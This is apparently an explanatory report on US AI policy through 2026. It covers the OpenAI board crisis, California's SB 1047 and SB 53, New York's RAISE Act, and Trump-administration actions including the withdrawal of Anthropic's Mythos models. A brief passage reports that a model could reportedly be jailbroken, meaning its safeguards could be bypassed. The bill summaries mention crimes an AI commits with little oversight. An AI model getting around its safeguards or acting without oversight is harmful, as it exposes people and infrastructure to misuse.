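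Altman denied the accusations. He told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026)) and attributed his dispute with the board to "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on the merits of his case (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)).

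The vote count also counts against an EA coup. Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes, and only two directors, Toner and McCauley, had EA ties. Ortutay and O'Brien quote Toner tracing the decision to Sutskever's approach to her. But the other two directors who voted to remove Altman needed Toner's and McCauley's votes as well, and directors with closer ties to investors might have refused.

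EA's influence is clearer in what happened after the dismissal. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. That weekend the board also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which would have taken over its leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about this and remembered Toner as the merger's strongest supporter, though he did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles. A month before the dismissal, Toner had co-written a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying its own chatbot and contrasted this with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. Sutskever thought that writing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board.

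These recollections came partly in answer to OpenAI's lawyer, who had an interest in making the old board look compromised and asked about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. In any case, a director who puts the mission above the company's survival is doing roughly what OpenAI's structure required. Investors knew about that structure when they invested, but few seem to have expected anyone to act on it.

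### Investors turn on the movement

The directors' silence left others to explain the dismissal, and EA was easy to blame so soon after Bankman-Fried's conviction. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the benefits of AI. Khosla supported Harris the following year, which suggests that hostility to EA spread among investors regardless of party. The danger to investors in AI companies was practical, because a few directors with no shares had nearly destroyed a business worth tens of billions of dollars.

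Some EA supporters drew a related conclusion. Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile voluntary, EA-inspired governance was, and that the world shouldn't rely on it. In 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves and that governments had to step in. The crisis therefore pushed part of the safety camp towards legislation just as investors were becoming more suspicious of that camp's proposals.

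Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* instead blamed "raw money power", which the nonprofit board had been unable to withstand. The outcome fits that explanation better than the story of a powerful EA faction, since the directors with EA ties lost within five days. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" and that the company dissolved her team at the end of 2024, according to The Mendocino Voice.

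Accelerationists benefited from the crisis because it gave them a simple story about cautious people wrecking a successful company. Two weeks later Forbes identified Verdon as the man behind Beff Jezos, and national newspapers soon profiled his movement. It is hard to say how much of the movement's growth was due to the board, because Andreessen had published his manifesto a month before the dismissal and ChatGPT had been drawing people into arguments about AI all year. Follower counts and slogans in Twitter profiles are also weak evidence of how many people accepted the doctrine.

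### EA-funded staff in Washington

A separate dispute had started a month before the crisis. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows would lead lawmakers to focus on speculative catastrophes instead of present harms, and to favour rules that suited the leading AI companies. In December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped shape the reporting rules in Biden's executive order.

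The money and the placements were real, but their influence on policy is less clear. Outside groups have long funded fellowships in Congress because it has few technical experts and pays its staff poorly, and members remain free to ignore their fellows' advice. Politico also reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association. If paying for staff amounts to capture, the industry was doing it too. EA's funding differed mainly in that so much of it came from one donor with a strong view about which risks mattered most. Disclosing who pays each fellow would answer part of the criticism of both sides.

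To the tech right, the reports and the board crisis seemed to confirm each other. Within three months, people with EA ties had been involved in a failed attempt to remove the industry's best-known chief executive and in drafting a presidential order. Critics later directed the same suspicion at Anthropic, accusing it of seeking regulatory capture.

### What happened to the label

Organisations with EA roots have since become warier of the EA name. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the terminology and thought it a bit outdated, although her husband had led EA's largest funder and joined Anthropic that year. Effective Ventures, weakened by FTX, decided to split into independent organisations. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but this is weaker evidence of wariness, because the old name didn't mention EA either and the organisation said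 it made the change because it planned to work with more donors than Moskovitz and his wife.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many people stopped calling themselves effective altruists, and the movement's own surveys mostly miss those who have left. Even with a count, it would be hard to separate the effects of FTX's collapse, the board crisis and the emergence of AI safety as a profession, because they came so close together. Someone who took a job at an AI laboratory in 2025 could work on the same problems as an effective altruist in 2019 without needing to identify as one.

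Effective altruism's work on AI has continued even as the name has fallen out of use. 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make advanced AI go well, and Coefficient Giving still funds much of the research on AI safety. The label is a poor guide to influence, because people with long-standing ties to the movement can truthfully say they don't use it.

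## Why did California's SB 1047 split the industry?

SB 1047 would have legally required AI companies to try to prevent their most expensive models from causing disasters. The industry split over whether a state should impose that duty before any such disaster had happened, and over how much of the cost would fall on startups and open models. The split didn't follow party lines or the argument over "woke" culture. Musk and Hollywood's main actors' union supported the bill, while Andreessen's firm and Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed it.

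Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted the state to build a public computing cluster. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to FastDemocracy's record of it, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Investors then stepped up their campaign against it. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is", and compared it to the gang rivalry in *West Side Story*.

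### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but the dollar figure would rise only with inflation. The cost threshold therefore protected startups as computing got cheaper. If the price of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $25 million, a startup could afford them and still be exempt.

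SB 1047 required a developer to write a safety plan before training a covered model. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for dangers, what protections it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the plan, with secrets removed, and make senior staff responsible for following it. It also had to secure the model against theft and be able to promptly halt training and shut down the model and every copy under its control.

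The bill required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes an AI committed with little human oversight. Other harms of similar severity also counted. The developer could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required the developer to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, to have a yearly outside audit.

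Employees could report a breach of these rules to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, and the company could not punish them for it. They had the same protection if they reported a model that they reasonably believed posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law.

The bill had been stricter until August. Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) describes several of the changes that Wiener accepted that month. Together, the August amendments removed:

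- the criminal penalty for perjury, which applied to false statements in a company's safety certificate
- the Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator, although a smaller board survived inside an existing agency
- the requirement to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, in favour of the more familiar legal duty to take "reasonable care"
- civil penalties for violations that had neither caused harm nor created an imminent threat
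- duties on anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data

### A $200 million model and a $5 million adaptation

Suppose a laboratory spends $200 million training a model, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and lets anyone download it. A startup then spends $5 million fine-tuning the model to draft contracts.

The laboratory has all the duties described above. If it neglected them and harm followed, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation ($20 million) and up to 30% for a later one ($60 million). The $20 million is only 4% of the smallest financial loss that counts as a critical harm, but the attorney general could also seek damages, which had no fixed limit.

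The startup has none of these duties, because it falls below the $10 million limit and so isn't a "developer" under the bill. An injured customer could still sue it under ordinary law, with or without the bill.

SB 1047 would have required an AI laboratory's tests to consider how other people could modify its model, including by removing its safeguards. A company can watch for misuse and withdraw access if it keeps a model on its own servers, but not once thousands of people have downloaded it, so it would need more confidence in the model's safety before allowing downloads. This is the best reason to think the bill would have burdened open models more than closed ones.

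### The case against the bill

Opponents mostly wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI rather than people who build it. In a letter to Wiener on August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that federal law already prohibits biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The firm argued that new paperwork would favour large companies, which have "armies of lawyers", over startups, which would have to hire outside counsel. It also warned that developers would leave California and that Chinese companies were catching up quickly.

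Y Combinator organised a letter signed by more than 140 technology companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. In a second letter, quoted by Geek News Central (2024), the incubator argued that developers "cannot predict all possible applications of their models" and shouldn't be liable for misuse they never intended. Meta, which gives its Llama models away, told the Los Angeles Times that it shared Wiener's goals but feared the bill would harm open-source work.

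OpenAI mainly objected to the law coming from a state rather than the federal government. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that only a "clear federal framework" would keep the United States ahead of China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

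Wiener (2024) had already answered the investors in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He noted that the largest laboratories had publicly promised to do this kind of safety testing, so the bill would only require them to keep that promise. He also thought companies had little to gain by moving to Texas or Florida, because the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California. Developers of any size could already be sued if their models contributed to harm.

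If victims can already sue, the bill threatened startups less than investors claimed, but it also added less protection than its supporters hoped. It mainly added a requirement that companies plan and test in advance. Laws against bioweapons don't require this, because they apply to the attacker and not to the company whose model the attacker used.

Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the bill would soon cover many startups rests on a mistake. The firm counted three existing models that had been trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three had been trained from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26. The firm also wrote that early-stage startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that several had raised that much from investors, which isn't the same as spending it on one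 model.

The letter was right that the computing threshold would not stay high for long. It cites an estimate that the computing used to train AI models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer using 3 × 10^25 operations would pass the threshold of 10^26 in about ten months. But the bill would have covered only developers who also spent $100 million.

### Would developers have gone to prison?

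Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. This was false even before the amendments. The earlier text required a company to certify its safety measures under penalty of perjury, and *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. But perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a disaster would not have committed it.

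Andreessen Horowitz put the claim more accurately on its website, writing that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the regulator could send a developer to jail. Its lawyers conceded in the August letter that Wiener was "generally correct" about what perjury requires, but worried that executives would have to swear to vague predictions about risk and would list every conceivable danger to protect themselves. The objection was reasonable, and the August amendments largely met it. The final bill still required a senior executive to sign a yearly statement, but contained no criminal penalty for getting it wrong.

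The *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, organised by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also claimed that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". The version of the bill that Andreessen Horowitz attacked in August stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, and the final version required only reasonable care.

### Would it have ended open models?

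Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. If a developer had to be able to shut down every copy of its model, it could never let anyone download it. But the final text limits the shutdown duty to models and copies "controlled by a developer", which excludes copies that other people have downloaded to their own computers.

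In *Lies and deception*, Lovely, a journalist who supported the bill, points out that Li didn't mention Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her company. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the bill's text answers Li's argument better. Pelosi cited Li in her statement against the bill, which spread Li's mistake beyond the op-ed's readers.

A narrower version of the fear is more plausible. If an AI developer's tests showed that people could easily adapt its model to help make a pandemic virus, the bill would probably have stopped it from publishing the model, while a competitor with a closed model might have managed the same risk by monitoring its customers. Whether that counts as a flaw depends on how likely such a model is. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

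### Who supported it

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, backed the bill. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Hinton calling it "a very sensible approach" and saying the risks needed "legislation with real teeth". According to Lovely, more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, so many of these researchers disagreed publicly with their employers.

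Anthropic changed its position during the summer. In a July 23 letter, it said it might support the bill if Wiener amended it, particularly to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused rather than punish them before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted many but not all of its requests, according to his statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. A week later, in a letter covered in The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

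Anthropic had therefore helped to rewrite a bill that would regulate it, which is what critics of regulatory capture worry about. The changes reduced Anthropic's legal exposure, but they reduced its competitors' exposure equally, and the new $10 million limit helped startups, not Anthropic. The broader charge that large AI companies wanted the bill to protect them from small ones is hard to reconcile with the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

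Party loyalty explains little of the split. Wiener, Newsom, Pelosi and the eight members of Congress were all Democrats. Musk supported the bill in August, a month after endorsing Trump, while San Francisco's Democratic mayor, London Breed, opposed it (Ghaffary (2024)). Reid Hoffman, one of the Valley's largest donors to Democrats, also opposed it, as Andreessen did.

Attitudes to progressive culture don't explain the split any better. Musk and a progressive group both supported the bill, but for different reasons. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA was mostly worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill. Some critics concerned with present harms thought the bill largely ignored discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation. But the socialist magazine Jacobin covered it sympathetically, describing the fight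 as "capitalism versus humanity".

Money explains more of the split, but not all of it. Andreessen Horowitz had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, and Meta's strategy depended on open models. But Musk's xAI faced the same duties as OpenAI, and the two companies took opposite sides. Musk had worried about AI catastrophe for years, as had many of the researchers who signed. Beliefs about that danger seem to have divided people with similar financial interests. Pelosi's motives are less clear. Astral Codex Ten speculates that she wanted to deny Wiener, a likely candidate for her seat in Congress, a victory, but it relies on unnamed insiders.

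### Two polls with different questions

Both sides claimed public support. Opponents released a poll that Astral Codex Ten considered very biased and parodied as asking whether people supported a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would create a "GIANT BUREAUCRACY". Supporters and opponents then jointly worded a question that both considered fair. In response to that question, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support among Democrats, Republicans and technology workers.

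Poll wording matters so much because few people have a settled opinion about a technical state bill. Someone who first hears of the bill from a pollster has little to go on except the pollster's description. They will mostly react to whatever the question mentions, whether that is a new bureaucracy and damage to innovation or safety tests for the most powerful AI.

The jointly written question is better evidence because neither side could include its own arguments. It still doesn't show that 62% of Californians cared about the bill, or would have kept their opinion after a month of television advertisements. Support was broad but probably not strong. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), from Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, overstates the evidence in its title.

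### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day. A business coalition still opposed the amended bill, telling legislators in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set the same strict standards for a large model whether it was making critical decisions or performing a basic function. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

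However, Newsom rejected two of the opponents' main arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's point about small models has some merit. Starting in 2027, the state could have changed the bill's computing threshold but not its $100 million cost threshold, so the bill could never have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million. But its opponents had spent months demanding that it exempt smaller developers. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone wanted the bill rejected for regulating them too little, and blamed lobbying by Hoffman, Garry Tan and the investor Ron Conway, an important donor to Newsom. Lovely reports that Andreessen Horowitz had also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. None of this proves why Newsom vetoed the bill, but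 the bill he signed a year later suggests that the focus on large models wasn't his decisive objection.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, including Li, to recommend a different approach. Wiener used the group's report to write SB 53, and the state Senate passed the final version 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The bill still defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 training operations and takes no account of how people use the model (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025).

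| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company must publish its own plan and follow it |
| Release despite unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban |
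| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, plus some contractors and advisers | Staff responsible for safety risks |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

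SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do about risk. A large developer must publish its safety plan, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and tell the state about dangers from models it uses internally. If it breaks its own plan, the attorney general can sue. This gives companies a reason to promise little, although a weak plan would still be public.

SB 53 also defines an incident much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft made a critical harm more likely, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. SB 53 requires companies with less than $500 million in revenue to report serious incidents but sets no civil penalty for those that don't.

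The weaker law divided the industry less. Anthropic endorsed it before the signing, and two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also backed it. Business groups still opposed it, even though legislators had made several concessions to its critics. According to a California State Assembly analysis, these included removing independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. KQED headlined its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

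### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Its sponsor was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who later ran for Congress. The bill would have banned the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

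Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendments dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended version but still asked for a national law.

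California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. Congress has not overridden either, despite attempts to stop states from regulating AI. It is too early to judge how well the laws work. California doesn't have to publish its first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports until 2027, and those will be anonymous, so readers may not learn which companies reported a problem.

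## Did the tech right get the federal AI policy it wanted?

The tech right got much of what it wanted from Donald Trump in 2025 and much less afterwards. Trump repealed Biden's AI order and encouraged open models, but Congress refused to override state AI laws, and Trump made skilled foreign workers far more expensive to hire. In June 2026 his officials came close to imposing the licensing that the tech right had feared from Democrats when they made one company withdraw two models and pressed another to limit a release.

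The tech right's main demands had been fairly consistent since 2024, though Musk had broken ranks over regulation by supporting SB 1047.

| Demand | What happened | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal Biden's AI order | Trump rescinded it on his first day | Won |
| No licensing of models | Trump's 2026 order disclaims licensing, but officials then intervened against two companies' models | Won on paper, mostly lost in practice |
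| Federal preemption of state AI laws | The Senate rejected a moratorium; Trump ordered lawsuits instead | Not won |
| Freedom for open models | The 2025 plan encouraged them, and the 2026 framework leaves them out | Won so far |
| More skilled immigration | Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas | Lost |

### What Trump delivered in 2025

The repeal changed little for developers beyond ending some reporting duties. Three days later Trump signed a replacement that gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI plan. He also kept some of what Biden had set up. The Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it went on testing models that companies chose to submit. Anthropic and OpenAI had been submitting theirs since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

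In February 2025 Vice President Vance told foreign leaders at a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He added that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would help the public or the company. Investors had made the same argument against SB 1047 a few months earlier.

The AI Action Plan followed in July, on the same day as the order against "woke AI". It contained more than 90 proposals, including faster permits for data centres and support for open models, and it advised agencies to keep AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. But even at its most deregulatory, the administration used the plan to direct CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

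The tech right's most durable win has been on open models. The government's 2026 framework for seeing frontier models before their release leaves out open ones, though perhaps more for practical reasons than on principle. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that the framework depends on developers' cooperation, which the government can't expect from Chinese laboratories. One lobbyist told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese open models. If officials restrict those models by other means, American startups that build on them will lose some of their current freedom.

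### Why preemption failed in Congress

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions must affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican in charge of the Senate version, therefore tied the moratorium to broadband money, so that states regulating AI would risk losing funds.

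Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for children's safety. She then abandoned the compromise, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted for removal once it was clear the moratorium would fail, so the margin greatly overstates how many senators had opposed preemption from the start.

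Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill. Congress passed the bill without preemption, though it included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess AI, as Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes. Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an order on December 11 that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The order also told his advisers to draft a federal law to replace the state ones, with exceptions for areas including child safety.

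A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The federal government has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. The Supreme Court also weakened one likely argument, that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI. This opposition may well have discouraged some legislators, but California's SB 53 still took effect in January 2026.

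Supporters of preemption have been asking for less with each proposal. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it would have overridden only state laws that specifically regulate the development of models, and only for three years. In return, companies would have faced federal rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal proposal so far on frontier AI safety but thought its preemption clause was broad enough to make it harmful overall. The following month, the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the pair had introduced one part of the draft, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large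 developers.

### The quarrels over visas, children and jobs

Immigration divided Trump's supporters before he took office. In December 2024 he named Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as an AI adviser. Activists on the populist right attacked Krishnan for wanting to remove limits on green cards, which give permanent residence. The argument spread to the H-1B, a temporary visa that technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. Musk defended the programme, while Bannon called it a scam that let companies replace Americans with cheaper workers.

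Trump sided with Musk at first, saying he had always liked H-1B visas. In June 2024 he had gone further, promising on Sacks's podcast that foreigners who graduated from American colleges would get green cards automatically. But in September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for a year. A startup bringing in five engineers on salaries of $150,000 would owe $500,000 in fees, two-thirds of their combined first-year pay. Google or Meta could easily absorb that cost. On this issue, Trump's policy favoured large companies over the startups that Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed him to protect.

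The resistance over children's safety comes from a different complaint, that technology companies harmed a generation through social media and shouldn't be allowed to do it again with chatbots. In autumn 2025, after parents told senators about teenagers who had killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed banning AI companions for minors. Tech Policy Press found that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children that December, some covering chatbots. Narrow bills often had bipartisan support, but broader ones ran into the same dispute over whether federal rules should override state ones.

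Populists have achieved less on jobs. Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed making companies report layoffs caused by AI, and the Great American AI Act included a similar requirement for mass layoffs. But reporting layoffs doesn't prevent them, and many Republicans who worry about AI and employment would be reluctant to stop a business from automating.

These quarrels have different causes, which helps explain why the tech right couldn't settle them with one concession. A parent who wants limits on chatbots may have no objection to foreign engineers. A governor may like AI companies and still resent federal limits on the laws the state can pass. Preemption offended nearly all of these critics because it would have stopped states from acting on whichever harm each cared about.

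### The government starts holding models back

The administration's attitude to frontier models changed in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was better than any before it at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Bullock, officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and engaged with the issue mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Those concerns became much harder to dismiss as a Democratic excuse for regulation once a model could help break into banks or power grids.

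In early June Trump signed an order on advanced AI. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the order would ask companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a group led by the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying agency, was to work out the details. The order also set up a clearinghouse where companies and critical infrastructure operators could share information about software flaws and fixes.

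A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong discussion, said Trump had earlier declined to sign a nearly identical draft because it was too regulatory. The main difference was that the draft gave the government 90 days instead of 30. The critic considered the order a mistake, but called it a fairly major win for officials concerned about safety and a significant loss for "the Sacks/accelerationist wing".

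The administration argued that the order could protect the country from AI-assisted cyberattacks without regulating the industry. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, saw the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with risks it could no longer ignore. A government that gets access to a dangerous model a month early can repair its own systems before attackers can use the model. The James Madison Institute thought companies could achieve the same thing without any new legal authority by sharing new models with CAISI a few weeks before release.

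On June 12 the Commerce Department went much further by barring foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of the same model. It did so under export-control law, which normally governs sales of sensitive goods abroad. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, and restored them on July 1.

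Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the decision apparently followed a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, that someone could "jailbreak" a model, meaning get around its safeguards. If so, the government had a real security concern, because anyone with an account could use a model with Mythos's skills for hacking if its safeguards failed. But Transformer called the action "entirely arbitrary", because officials had run no formal test and set no threshold for how dangerous a model could be. It also found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked, since Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the episode as further evidence that companies needed more stable regulation.

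OpenAI's experience two weeks later suggests that the grudge wasn't the whole explanation. On June 26 the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI's president was a major donor to Trump's super PAC, so officials weren't simply punishing their opponents. Stratfor's analysts warned that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models.

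The industry had not expected this from a president it had supported. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described companies that had bet heavily on Trump as "reeling" and said some now missed Biden-style regulation. Companies at least knew in advance which models Biden's reporting rules covered.

### Does this amount to licensing?

The United States has no licensing system for AI, if a licence means permission that a company must have before it acts. Trump's order disclaims any intention to create one. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

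Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, argues that early access combined with pressure is a "de facto" licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes nearly the same argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. A company that declined to show the government its next model would know that the Commerce Department had recently forced two models off the market. It could sue and might well win, but 19 days is a long time to lose a leading product, and few court cases end that quickly.

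The argument has limits, because officials have openly intervened against only two companies' releases, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in November. Outsiders cannot see how the framework operates, so the government may also have held back other releases in private. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August and has never published it. Conner lists basic unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and whether a company may also share a model with foreign governments.

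The system's secrecy makes it worse for the tech right than an ordinary licence would be. A startup can check whether published rules apply to it and challenge a refusal. When the framework is unpublished, contacts in the administration matter more, and large companies usually have them. The James Madison Institute warned that any federal choke point on model releases would eventually become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. Opponents of Democratic proposals often made the same argument, and it also applies to a system run by Republicans.

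### Calls to slow down, and the charge of capture

On July 28, while the administration was improvising, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In this kind of development, AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The signatories wanted the means to slow it down but did not ask for an immediate halt.

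Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk supported him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law with five main elements:

- mandatory risk assessments
- testing by outsiders
- government evaluators inside the laboratories
- power for the government to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

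The waiting period is the most unusual of these. If a company used each model to help build a much stronger one every six months, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about nine months, and the company would produce four generations in three years instead of six. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei opposes a general pause.

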